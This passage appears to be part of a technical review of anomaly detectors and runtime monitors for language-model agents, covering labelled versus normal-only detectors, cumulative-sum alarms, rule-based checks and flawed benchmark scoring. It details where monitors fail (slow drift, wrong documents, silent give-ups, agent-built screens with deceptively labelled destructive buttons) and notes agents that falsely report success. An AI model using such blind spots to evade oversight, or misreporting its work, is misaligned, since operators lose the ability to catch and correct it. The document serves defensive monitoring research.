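Results on chains of errors fit this explanation. When several actions in a puzzle fail, the first error often causes the later ones. The table gives recall by position in the chain, with every detector set to the threshold described above.

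| Failed action | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | DeepSAD | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Last | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

XGBoost outperformed the three baselines only on the last error. On the first error, they did at least as well without labelled anomalies. An operator who wants to stop a run before an error spreads would gain little from the labels XGBoost needs, at least with these features.

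### Silent failures in two agent systems

In November 2025, Pathak and colleagues compared detectors on whole traces from two teams of agents. The first team answers questions about the stock market with 3 agents and 9 tools. The second researches and writes documents with 9 agents and 6 tools. To get varied behaviour, the researchers changed the users' questions, the language model and the quality of the agents' instructions. They call a failure silent if it raises no clear error signal, but the term has a different meaning in MAADBench. Their dataset is separate from SILENT-Bench.

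The paper labels a trace as anomalous if it contains a cycle, a recorded error or drift. Drift means that the agents left the path an expert had set for that question. Most traces in both datasets are anomalous by these rules (2,921 of the stock traces and 573 of the 894 writing traces). The paper gives the stock dataset's size as 4,275 traces, but its class counts add up to 4,725, which also fits the published accuracies.

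All the detectors used the 16 trace features described earlier. The table shows the results on the stock test set, with counts and precision worked out from the published scores. SVDD is the support vector data description of Tax and Duin, and k-means flags traces in small or sparse clusters.

| Detector | Accuracy | Missed, of 438 anomalies | False alarms, of 271 normal traces | Precision at 1% prevalence |
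|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (labelled) | 0.980 | 13 | 1 | 0.73 |
| SVDD (normal only) | 0.965 | 16 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Isolation forest (normal only) | 0.891 | 14 | 63 | 0.04 |
| K-means (unlabelled) | 0.853 | 20 | 84 | 0.03 |

XGBoost and SVDD, which Pathak and colleagues describe as comparable, missed almost the same number of anomalies, but SVDD raised nine false alarms and XGBoost only one. If 1% of traces were anomalous, about three quarters of XGBoost's alerts would be real anomalies, compared with about a quarter of SVDD's. XGBoost's figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm.

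On the smaller writing dataset, XGBoost missed 1 of 86 anomalies and raised 6 false alarms on 49 normal traces. SVDD missed 2 and raised 12, while the isolation forest missed 7 and raised 8. The isolation forest is the better of the two normal-only detectors if false alarms matter more than misses. The researchers tuned the detectors on validation data that included anomalies, so even SVDD's results depend partly on labels.

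These tests were probably easier than detecting failures in a live system. The most important features for both XGBoost and SVDD included the numbers of tools, agents, steps and unique steps. Comparing total steps with unique steps is nearly the same as checking the rule for a cycle, which is that some agent or tool ran more than once. The recorded errors can be found by reading the error status, as the researchers' own labelling script does.

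Drift is harder to detect, and it accounts for the anomalies that both detectors missed. On the stock data, SVDD missed 16 anomalies, including all 13 that XGBoost missed. Those 13 were mostly short traces that left the expected path without a cycle or an error, so their step counts, token use and timings looked normal. If the support agent read one irrelevant document and then replied, its trace would be hard to detect for the same reason. Labels couldn't help XGBoost here because the features hardly distinguish these traces from normal ones.

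The overall miss rate is about 3%, but the rate for drift alone may be much higher. The paper doesn't report how many anomalies had no cycle or error. Its counts allow for as few as 192 in the whole stock dataset, or about 29 in the test set. If there were that few, XGBoost would have missed nearly half of them.

### Screens that agents build

Some agents also build the screen that a user sees, by sending a structured description of its buttons, forms and data. A description can be technically valid and still deceive the user, for example with a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes the account. Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, generated 3,000 harmless screen descriptions and altered others to make 1,000 malicious ones. They reduced each to 18 features:

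- eight for structure: the number of components, number of component types, depth, branching, density, size in bytes, and the shares of containers and action components
- five for content: label length, variety of the text, sensitive keywords, mismatches between labels and actions, and the average of numerical settings
- three for data sources: the number of links to data, whether any link is sensitive, and how often components share a source
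- two for timing: the variation in timestamps and the interval between screens

AegisUI trained the isolation forest on unlabelled data, a non-recurrent autoencoder on harmless screens only, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on labelled data. The test set had 200 attacks and 600 harmless screens.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
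| Isolation forest | 87 | 28 | 0.552 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 | 0.762 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 148 | 3 | 0.843 | 0.952 |

As with the stock data, labels mainly reduced false alarms. The random forest caught only one more attack than the autoencoder but raised 36 fewer false alarms. If 1% of cases were attacks, the random forest's precision would be about 0.60 and the autoencoder's about 0.10.

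The isolation forest's low F1 is partly due to its threshold. Uddin and Hajira used scikit-learn's automatic setting for it, but set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on harmless training data. The two detectors' AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, are much closer. Also, a quarter of the isolation forest's training data was malicious.

Uddin and Hajira break down the results by type of attack only for the random forest, and only in words:

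- Layout abuse adds many nested components. The random forest caught every case.
- Phishing adds fields for passwords or card numbers, and the detector caught it reliably.
- Data leakage connects a display to private data. The detector missed cases where the field's name contained no suspicious keyword.
- Workflow attacks reorder steps, for example to approve something before checking it. Detection was moderate.
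- Manipulative screens put harmless labels on destructive buttons, and were the hardest to detect.

A changed button label hardly affects the features. The mismatch score is the number of mismatched buttons divided by the number of components, so one mismatched button among 20 components gives a score of 0.05. The other 17 features stay almost the same.

An isolation forest is unlikely to separate such a screen early. Each cut has a 1 in 18 chance of using the mismatch score. If the highest mismatch score in the subsample is 0.2, a random cut on that score falls between 0 and 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Each cut therefore has about a 1.4% chance of separating this screen from those without mismatches, which rises to roughly 11% over eight cuts. Scoring each button separately, and giving the screen the score of its worst button, would avoid the division by 20.

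The unlabelled detectors also benefited from knowledge of the attacks. Uddin and Hajira designed both the attacks and the features, and the mismatch score measures exactly what the manipulative screens contain. They also rejected a larger autoencoder because it reconstructed the attacks too well, which they could discover only by testing it on attacks. An operator with no record of past attacks might not do as well.

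### What labels cost

Ma and colleagues estimate the cost of labelling a trace by valuing annotators' time at $20 an hour. Three experts spent a total of about 27 minutes labelling each Who&When trace, which comes to about $9.20. For TRAIL, another dataset of agent errors, five people spent a total of 115 minutes on each trace, or about $38. Generating and running a MAADBench trace cost about 8 cents, and its automatic labels were practically free. But automatic labelling requires tasks with known answers, and an operator rarely has those answers for real customers' requests.

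A few labels can help a lot. The 5% of anomalies labelled for DeepSAD come to about 135 wrong actions. At MAADBench's failure rate, a reviewer would find that many by checking about 700 randomly chosen actions. If only 1% of actions were wrong, the reviewer would have to check about 13,500.

Zavrak measured how detection of tampered tool calls improves with more labels. On sessions from RAS-Eval, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.584 with 1% of the training labels, 0.707 with 5%, 0.800 with 10% and 0.944 with all of them. Ten per cent is about 350 sessions, which would cost roughly $3,200 to label at the Who&When rate. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the AUROC was only 0.635 with 10% of the labels and 0.733 with all of them. Training the network on harmless sessions first did not reliably reduce the number of labels it needed.

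The best detector also depends on the number of labels. Han and colleagues reported in 2022 that most detectors designed for partly labelled data needed only 1% of anomalies labelled to beat the best unsupervised detector. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), Yao, Hou and colleagues found that this specialised design is useful only when labels are very scarce. On tabular data with 1% of anomalies labelled, the specialised detector DevNet had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.555, against 0.521 for CatBoost, an ordinary classifier similar to XGBoost. With 10% labelled, CatBoost led by 0.715 to 0.666. XGBoost reached only 0.241 with 1% labelled, so its success on MAADBench doesn't show how well it would do with few labels.

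### Anomalies that nobody has labelled

All three comparisons tested the detectors trained with labels on kinds of anomaly they had seen in training. The gaps therefore show how much labels help with known anomalies, but an operator also has to worry about new ones.

Suppose the support company has labelled many looping sessions and no other anomalies, and represents each session by its pairs of consecutive calls. A decision tree can separate the loops from normal sessions by checking whether read–read occurs more than once, so it needs no other feature. The wrong-order session contains no read–read pair, so the tree classifies it as normal, whereas the one-class SVM in the earlier example placed it well outside the boundary.

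Labels can make a detector worse at finding kinds of anomaly that weren't labelled. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared Deep SVDD, trained only on normal data, with DeepSAD, which also received labelled examples of one kind of anomaly. On records of radio-spectrum misuse, DeepSAD raised recall on that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to more than 93%, but lowered recall on two dissimilar kinds by more than 50%.

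The harm occurred when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. When they were very different, recall on other kinds of anomaly mostly stayed the same or improved. These experiments used images and sensor data and predate language-model agents, but many agent errors also resemble normal steps, so the harmful case may be common. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also argues that supervised models can't extrapolate to kinds of failure missing from past logs, and that those logs tend to omit subtle and slowly developing failures.

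An operator can run both types of detector, using a labelled one for known problems and one trained only on normal data for everything else. The normal-only detector will produce most of the false alarms, so it needs its own limit on alerts. It is uncertain how well this would work on agents, because the baselines' results on MAADBench were so weak. A direct test would leave one type of error, or all the traces from one language model, out of the labelled training data and then measure recall on the omitted traces. MAADBench already has the labels for both experiments.

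## Alarms during a run: sequence models against simple distances

An operator who wants to stop an agent before it does damage needs an alarm while the session is still running. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests such alarms on language-model agents, using monitors that learn only from normal sessions. It compares recurrent networks that predict the next step with distance measures that score each step alone. These are mostly relatives of the LSTM autoencoder, the one-class SVM and the isolation forest, rather than those detectors themselves. Dubey mentions isolation forests as baselines but does not list one among the monitors tested.

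Dubey collected 2,823 sessions from agents running on two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all small or older models, so current agents may fail differently. In most tests, Dubey injected a fault, such as a loop, a series of tool errors, a change of goal or a corrupted tool result, so the step where it began is known. The paper's introduction counts 770 sessions with live agents and real tools, but a later section describes all 2,823 that way, so it is unclear how realistic the data are.

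### Two ways to score a step

In its basic version, the monitor receives 43 numbers per step, in three groups that Dubey calls channels:

- 32 numbers for the text, computed from its three-character sequences without a language model
- 4 numbers for how improbable the agent's own words were, according to the agent's model
- 7 numbers for the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error

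Dubey's main sequence model is an echo-state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay at their random starting values:

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A[hₜ; xₜ; 1]

The random matrices W and V mix past steps into the hidden state h in many ways, and α sets how quickly that state changes. Training fits only A, which picks out the mixtures that help predict the next step. Fitting A is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so training took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a GRU. A step's surprise is its squared prediction error relative to the usual error on normal sessions. It is taken from the worst-predicted feature in each channel and averaged over several random networks.

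The Mahalanobis distance has no memory. It measures how far a step lies from normal steps, which have mean μ and covariance Σ. The formula is the square root of the one that Malhotra and colleagues applied to reconstruction errors:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With 43 features, Σ has 946 distinct entries, so a few dozen short sessions may give a poor estimate of it. Mittag and colleagues list sensitivity to this estimate as the detector's main limitation, along with its assumption that normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Even so, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends a version of the detector as a default for detecting failures in robots, because it is simple and needs no additional training.

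A simpler distance can also work on language-model agents. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs, ignoring correlations between features. The largest distance in a run detected failure with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps. However, many operators can't access an agent's activations.

### Adding up weak evidence

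A fault may make every step slightly odd without making any step very odd. Dubey handles this with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from 1954:

S₀ = 0

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t, in standard deviations above its normal mean, and κ is an allowance the monitor subtracts at every step. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. S falls when zₜ is below κ, though never below zero, so ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out.

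Suppose κ is 0.5, the threshold is 3, and a fault begins at step 4 of a support agent's session.

| Step | Surprise z | Cumulative sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | max(0, 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) = 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | max(0, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5) = 0 |
| 4, fault begins | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 + 1.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.2 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 3.1, alarm |

A detector that scored each step separately, with a threshold of 2, would never raise an alarm here. But the cumulative sum would also have missed the fault if the session had ended at step 5. If the fault had instead produced a surprise of 6 at step 4, both methods would have raised an alarm immediately.

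Dubey keeps a separate sum for each channel and uses the largest, because averaging over all the features can hide a fault. If the four numbers for improbable words each rose by 3 standard deviations and the other 39 stayed normal, the average over all 43 would rise by only 0.28. This is below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum would tend to stay near zero. To set the threshold, Dubey takes the highest sum from each session in a separate set of normal sessions and chooses the value that only 5% of these sums exceed.

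Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies the theory of such alarms to text that a language model is generating. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the alarm. The average run length to false alarm, γ, is the mean number of normal steps before a false alarm. For large γ, no detector can have an average delay much shorter than

ln γ / D

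where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of faulty steps from normal ones, or the average evidence that each faulty step provides. The best κ is halfway between the mean scores of normal and faulty steps. An operator without examples of faults doesn't know the second mean and has to guess.

If an agent's sessions have ten steps and the operator accepts a false alarm in about 1% of them, γ is about 1,000 and ln γ is 6.9. Even an ideal detector would then need about seven steps to detect a fault that provides one unit of evidence per step, and many sessions would end before that.

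### How much time a fault leaves

Dubey's results depend on time in the same way. In 1,002 sessions with injected faults, the echo-state network with cumulative sums detected 645 faults and the Mahalanobis distance detected 429. The network's detection rate was higher by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, by 0.14 with four to eight steps, and by 0.40 with nine or more.

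Some of these sessions may be simulated, since Dubey's plot of a combined detector, apparently for the same data, includes a simulator with long sessions. AFTraj-2K, a dataset built by other researchers, provides better evidence. Only 53 of the 771 failures had at least nine steps left, and of these the network detected 51% and the Mahalanobis distance 17%. Neither detected any of the 61% of failures with three steps or fewer left.

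The distance can also be the better choice. On two of Dubey's datasets with short sessions, a variant called Δ-Mahalanobis, which presumably scores the change from one step to the next, had AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.665, against 0.777 and 0.556 for the network. Averaged over eight datasets, the two were practically equal, at 0.807 and 0.802. Combining them raised the average to 0.826, but the combination needed labelled failures to set its weights and was no better than the stronger of the two on seven of the eight datasets. With the combination, though, an operator doesn't have to know in advance which one will work.

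A difference in the number of steps left after a fault can also look like a difference between agents. The network detected 57% of faults in a Qwen agent and 38% in a Gemini agent doing the same kind of task. However, the Qwen sessions had a median of eight steps left after the fault, and the Gemini sessions had four. Among sessions with a similar number of steps left, the rates were 56% and 53%.

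In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used a cumulative-sum alarm on an agent that operates a desktop computer, where failures often last dozens of steps. Their alarm combines six signals, such as unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. They compared it with a cumulative sum of the agent's token count and with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps. They set every threshold on successful sessions to keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit with 95% confidence. The table gives recall on 71 failures.

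| Alarm | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signals | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Token count | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Step count | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

At a 10% budget, the six signals caught about five more failures than either simple alarm. In a separate calculation at the same budget, half of the detected failures had at least 31 steps left when the alarm went off, which would give a supervisor plenty of time to intervene. The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several programs, but none in media-player or document tasks, where the agent typically made a quick mistake and confidently reported success.

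### How much the network itself contributes

Dubey found that most of the echo-state network's advantage over other sequence models came from its alarm rule, which keeps a separate sum for each channel. A GRU with the same rule did better than the echo-state network. Dubey gives no figures for this comparison, which used simulated telemetry. The simulator generates each step's 43 numbers directly, without running an agent, so Dubey designed the signs of each fault. The echo-state network's detection rate of 71% in the simulator, with false alarms in 4.4% of normal sessions, therefore does not indicate how well it would perform on real agents.

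The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem. The echo-state network keeps information from earlier steps and its alarm adds up evidence, while the distance does neither. Using the same cumulative-sum alarm with the distance would show whether the network's memory is needed.

Itkin ran a similar comparison on hallucinations in text, using detectors trained on labelled words. The table gives each detector's mean delay on the hallucinations it caught, at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

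| Detector | Mean delay in tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token alone | 30.8 |
| Decision trees, each token alone | 17.9 |
| Decision trees with cumulative sum | 13.4 |
| GRU with cumulative sum | 11.5 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from scoring each token better. The cumulative sum contributed most of the rest, and the GRU's further gain of 1.9 tokens was within the margin of error. The GRU version caught only 24% of hallucinations at this setting, so its short delay on those it caught doesn't make it a reliable alarm.

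In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare a sequence model, OAT, more directly with the SVM and the isolation forest. They trained OAT on about 80 successful sessions and used it to find the steps that caused failures in other sessions. OAT treats the steps as points on a continuous curve and scores each one by its reconstruction error. Its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.589 for an isolation forest and 0.569 for a one-class SVM that scored each step separately. When each detector flagged a fixed number of steps, the F1 scores were 0.42 for OAT and 0.41 for both baselines. OAT also outperformed a recurrent network that predicts the next step.

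OAT's small lead may understate the value of using the order of steps. Its input is the hidden states of a language model that has already processed the earlier steps, so if the SVM and the forest received the same vectors, they also had some information about those steps. OAT can't serve as a live alarm in its published form because it rescales each session to a standard length, which requires the session's full length.

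### Moving a monitor to another agent

A monitor trained on one agent may be useless on another, even when both do the same work. Dubey trained a monitor on sessions from Qwen2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised alarms on 75% of normal sessions. After recalibration on normal Llama sessions, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The faults were therefore detectable, but the monitor had learned what was normal for Qwen.

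Kumar and colleagues' alarm transferred better. It had an AUROC of 0.717 after they replaced the agent's planning model, but its false-alarm rate tripled. A monitor can therefore still rank sessions usefully when its threshold is no longer valid.

Recalibrating Dubey's network takes seconds of computing, but someone first has to collect new sessions (Dubey uses at least 15) and confirm that they are normal. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, can also cause false alarms. At a high temperature, a monitor raised alarms on 36% of normal sessions even though it had been calibrated on normal sessions at that temperature.

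### Faults that leave little evidence

On AFTraj-2K, the network's AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm setting it detected only 4.8% of failures, or about 37 of 771. If it also flagged 5% of the 1,111 normal sessions, about 40% of its alarms were correct, roughly the same as for random alarms on this dataset. Like detector B in the insider-threat example, it ranked many failures above the typical normal session but few above the highest-scoring normal sessions.

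Some kinds of corrupted content were hard to detect. Depending on the dataset, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, but only 0% to 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document and 5% to 50% of badly formatted tool results. An agent that receives the wrong document may keep working as usual, so its timings and actions look normal.

Dubey then added nine features that describe content, such as how well a tool's result matches the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%. When the old and new features shared one false-alarm budget, it rose only to 45%, so part of the larger gain may come from allowing more alarms. A wrong number in the right format still can't be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

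Failures that nobody injected were even harder to detect. Of 30 sessions run at a high temperature, 11 failed, including seven in which the agent silently gave up. The monitors' AUROC on these sessions was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. The sample is small, but the low scores may also arise because a session that stops early has fewer steps in which surprise can build up.

A cumulative sum can also miss slow changes, even though it is designed to detect small, lasting shifts. If the agent drifts gradually, a network given the current step can still predict the next one well, so the surprise stays below κ and the sum never grows. Dubey's monitors caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five datasets but missed slow ones.

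Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated walking robots and found similar limits. Monitors based on prediction error hardly ever raised an alarm when the distortion grew more slowly than a certain rate. They also missed distortions that rose and fell in a regular cycle, at every strength tested. A one-legged robot sometimes fell within 25 steps of the start of the distortion, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data.

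Hong also tried a cumulative sum, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases, even without distortion. The robots' normal prediction error drifts over time, and if it stays above κ for a while, the sum keeps growing even though nothing is wrong. Setting the threshold on whole normal sessions, as Dubey does, limits these false alarms, but the higher threshold also delays real alarms.

### Computing costs

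The echo-state network takes about 200 microseconds to score a step. Dubey describes the Mahalanobis distance as needing a fiftieth of the computation, which would be about 4 microseconds. But preparing the full set of features takes a median of 674 microseconds, so switching to the distance would reduce the total by only about a fifth. Both totals are under a millisecond, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs to produce a step. Training time could matter more to an operator who recalibrates often, though even the GRU's 68 seconds is short.

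Using a language model as a judge requires a model call for each check. Dubey's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected 55% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases. Using these measured error rates, Dubey also simulated a system that calls the judge only when the monitor flags a step as suspicious. This system made 6% as many calls as judging every step, but kept only 43% of the detections.

### Checks that need no training

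Simple rules did better than the monitor on tasks where the correct procedure was known. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results and another that confirms the agent made every required call. On the same sessions, the results were:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on 63 normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 |
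| Both checks | 96% | 0 |

If 1% of sessions failed, only about 3% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. The checks had an advantage because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in this data. On 120 new sessions, with the rules unchanged, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 normal sessions, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The checks also needed no recalibration for Llama 3.1, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on the ten normal sessions.

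A third check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce. It raised no alarms on 1,825 normal sessions and caught 46% of the injected context corruption, nearly always within one step. A rule that looks for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven sessions that gave up silently. Writing such rules requires knowing what a correct session must contain, which is easy for an invoice total and much harder for an open-ended research task.

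Dubey also used the checks to repair failed sessions, by returning the agent to an earlier step and telling it which check had failed. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same step. Over the 120 sessions, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%. Repairs worked less well after the monitor's alarms, because a retry usually helped only after a change of goal. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again, so the alarm was mainly useful for ending the session sooner.

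## Scoring rules and trivial detectors that distort comparisons

Dubey's hand-written checks were simple, but they used knowledge of what a correct session must contain. On some benchmarks, rules without such knowledge can match or beat trained detectors, so a high score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector recognises anomalies. The problem is best documented for sensor data, the source of much of the LSTM autoencoder's reputation, and it has since appeared in tests on language-model agents.

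### Point adjustment

An anomaly in a sensor log often lasts for hundreds of time steps, and the labels usually mark every one, although an operator may need only one alert. This labelling is why recall never exceeded 0.08 in the 2016 LSTM autoencoder experiments. Since 2018, many researchers have instead used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as flagged if the detector flags at least one step in it. They then calculate precision, recall and F1 from the adjusted results.

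Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains ten anomalous segments of 100 steps each, and a detector flags 5% of all steps at random. It flags about 50 anomalous steps and 450 normal ones, so its precision is 0.10, its recall 0.05 and its F1 about 0.07. The probability that it flags at least one step in a given segment is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. Point adjustment then counts every step in that segment as detected, which raises recall to 0.994, precision to 994 / (994 + 450), or 0.69, and F1 to about 0.81.

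A useful detector might flag every step in five of the segments and no normal steps. Its F1 is 0.67 with or without point adjustment, so it ranks below the random detector when scores are adjusted.

Longer segments make this worse. If the segments lasted 1,000 steps, flagging 0.5% of steps at random would give an adjusted F1 of about 0.97. In SWaT, a real benchmark from a water treatment testbed, anomalies last 1,094 steps on average and make up 12.7% of the data, according to the project page for *The Elephant in the Room* (2024).

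The score rises because point adjustment groups the anomalous steps but still counts normal steps one at a time. If researchers also grouped the normal steps into stretches of 100, the random detector would raise a false alarm in 99.4% of them.

The reason for adjusting is still sound, since an operator may need only one alert to act. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) defends adjustment as closer to how live alerting works, but proposes counting each segment as one event and giving credit only for alerts within its first k steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) prefers a composite F-score combining the share of segments found with the precision of individual steps. The next table gives the random detector's F1 under these and other rules.

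| Scoring rule | F1 of random flags |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 0.81 |
| Point adjustment, only for alerts in a segment's first 10 steps | 0.43 |
| Point adjustment, only if more than 20% of the segment is flagged | 0.07 |
| Composite F-score | 0.18 |
| One count per segment and per false alarm | 0.04 |

The useful detector scores 0.67 under all six rules, so only ordinary point adjustment puts it behind the random one.

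### Random scores and untrained networks

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five popular benchmarks. The detectors included LSTM-VAE, a variational autoencoder built from LSTMs. Of the benchmarks, SWaT and WADI come from scaled-down water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from servers. The table gives the F1 with point adjustment, then without it.

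| Dataset | Random scores | LSTM-VAE | Untrained LSTM | Size of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 → 0.216 | 0.805 → 0.775 | 0.869 → 0.789 | 0.873 → 0.781 |
| WADI | 0.965 → 0.109 | 0.380 → 0.227 | 0.695 → 0.331 | 0.694 → 0.353 |
| MSL | 0.931 → 0.190 | 0.678 → 0.212 | 0.427 → 0.236 | 0.812 → 0.239 |
| SMAP | 0.961 → 0.227 | 0.756 → 0.235 | 0.699 → 0.229 | 0.675 → 0.229 |
| SMD | 0.804 → 0.080 | 0.808 → 0.435 | 0.893 → 0.466 | 0.896 → 0.494 |

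With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published detectors on every dataset except SMD, whose anomalies are rarer and shorter. Without point adjustment, random scores do no better than flagging everything. But LSTM-VAE beats flagging everything by only about 0.02 and 0.01 on the two spacecraft datasets.

The untrained LSTM is an encoder-decoder with random weights. Its output is always close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input:

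‖w − w′‖ ≈ ‖w‖

An untrained network gives a high score to a sudden spike in a sensor. Without adjustment, this network beat LSTM-VAE on four of the five datasets. On SWaT, its F1 was 0.789, compared with 0.775 for LSTM-VAE.

Some neural detectors did beat the simple baselines. GDN, which learns how sensors depend on one another, had an unadjusted F1 of 0.57 on WADI, against 0.353 for using the size of the input as the anomaly score. Kim and colleagues write that GDN beat both baselines on all five datasets, but in their table it scores below both on MSL. They also chose every threshold for the best F1 on the test data, so all the scores are higher than an operator could expect.

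As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose adjusting a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it, and averaging the F1 over all values of K. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained LSTM encoder-decoder and 0.41 for random scores. They don't report it for the untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.88 comes from training.

### Flawed datasets and the replies

Better scoring can't correct flaws in the dataset. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and the group behind SMD. They found anomalies that were trivially easy, implausibly common, wrongly labelled or concentrated near the end of the log.

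For each of Yahoo's 367 series, they searched for a single line of code that would pick out the anomalies. Often it only had to test whether a value jumps by more than a fixed amount b:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > b

One line of code was enough for 316 of the series. A constant limit worked for 193 of these, and the others needed a limit that changes with the recent average and spread. Wu and Keogh fitted the limits to the known answers, so these lines are not usable detectors. But they show that most of the anomalies are too obvious to reveal whether a complex detector is better than a simple one.

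Labelling errors can also reverse a ranking. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that should have been labelled, such as Independence Day and a large protest march. A detector that found those seven and missed the five labelled ones would have a recall of zero. In the Yahoo data, many series end soon after their last anomaly, so flagging the final point has a good chance of being right.

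Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon these datasets. They also said they knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning beats much simpler methods. They released a replacement archive in which every series has exactly one anomaly.

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, accept much of this criticism but object to the replacement. Real logs usually contain several anomalies, and marking only the most prominent one leaves other odd regions labelled as normal. They also argue that easy anomalies can be worth keeping, because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them.

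Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets, with separate series for tuning. They compared 40 detectors on it and found that statistical methods and simpler neural networks often beat elaborate ones. Neural networks were more promising on data with several variables, and large pretrained models on anomalies that last a single step. An agent's trace usually has many features per step, so the result for several variables is more relevant here. The selection of data may favour established methods, because for part of the single-variable collection they kept only series on which at least one existing detector did well.

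Later work mostly supports simple methods. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) cites a comparison in which PCA reconstruction with rescaled errors beat both other simple methods and complex networks. Reconstruction can therefore work well without an LSTM. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues for linear models that need no iterative training.

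*Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports that two modern networks scored by reconstruction error had an AUROC of only 0.22 on SWaT. The networks must have rebuilt abnormal windows more accurately than normal ones, as the variational autoencoder did with blurred images. Anomaly Transformer, whose score relies only partly on reconstruction error, reached 0.81 on the same data. These results support the narrower criticism that reconstruction error can be a poor anomaly score even when the network is capable.

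Developers of new neural detectors have started using the stricter tests. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD without point adjustment, and *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) tests an autoencoder on the same benchmark.

These findings remove much of the favourable evidence for LSTM autoencoders without proving that the method is bad. An adjusted F1 of 0.8 or 0.9 on the older benchmarks is uninformative, because random scores do equally well. The 2016 experiments predate point adjustment, but they compared the autoencoder only with another LSTM. An LSTM autoencoder is a fairly simple network by current standards, so a finding that simple networks beat elaborate ones doesn't necessarily count against it.

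### Reporting the best of many runs

Most newer measures give partial credit for alerts close to an anomaly. Affiliation F1 gives more credit the closer the alert is. VUS-PR, which Liu and Paparrizos recommend, widens each anomalous segment by a margin and averages the area under the precision–recall curve over several margins.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could still get high scores, using the 250 series in Wu and Keogh's archive and six real detectors, including an isolation forest. The table gives the share of series on which a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score.

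| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
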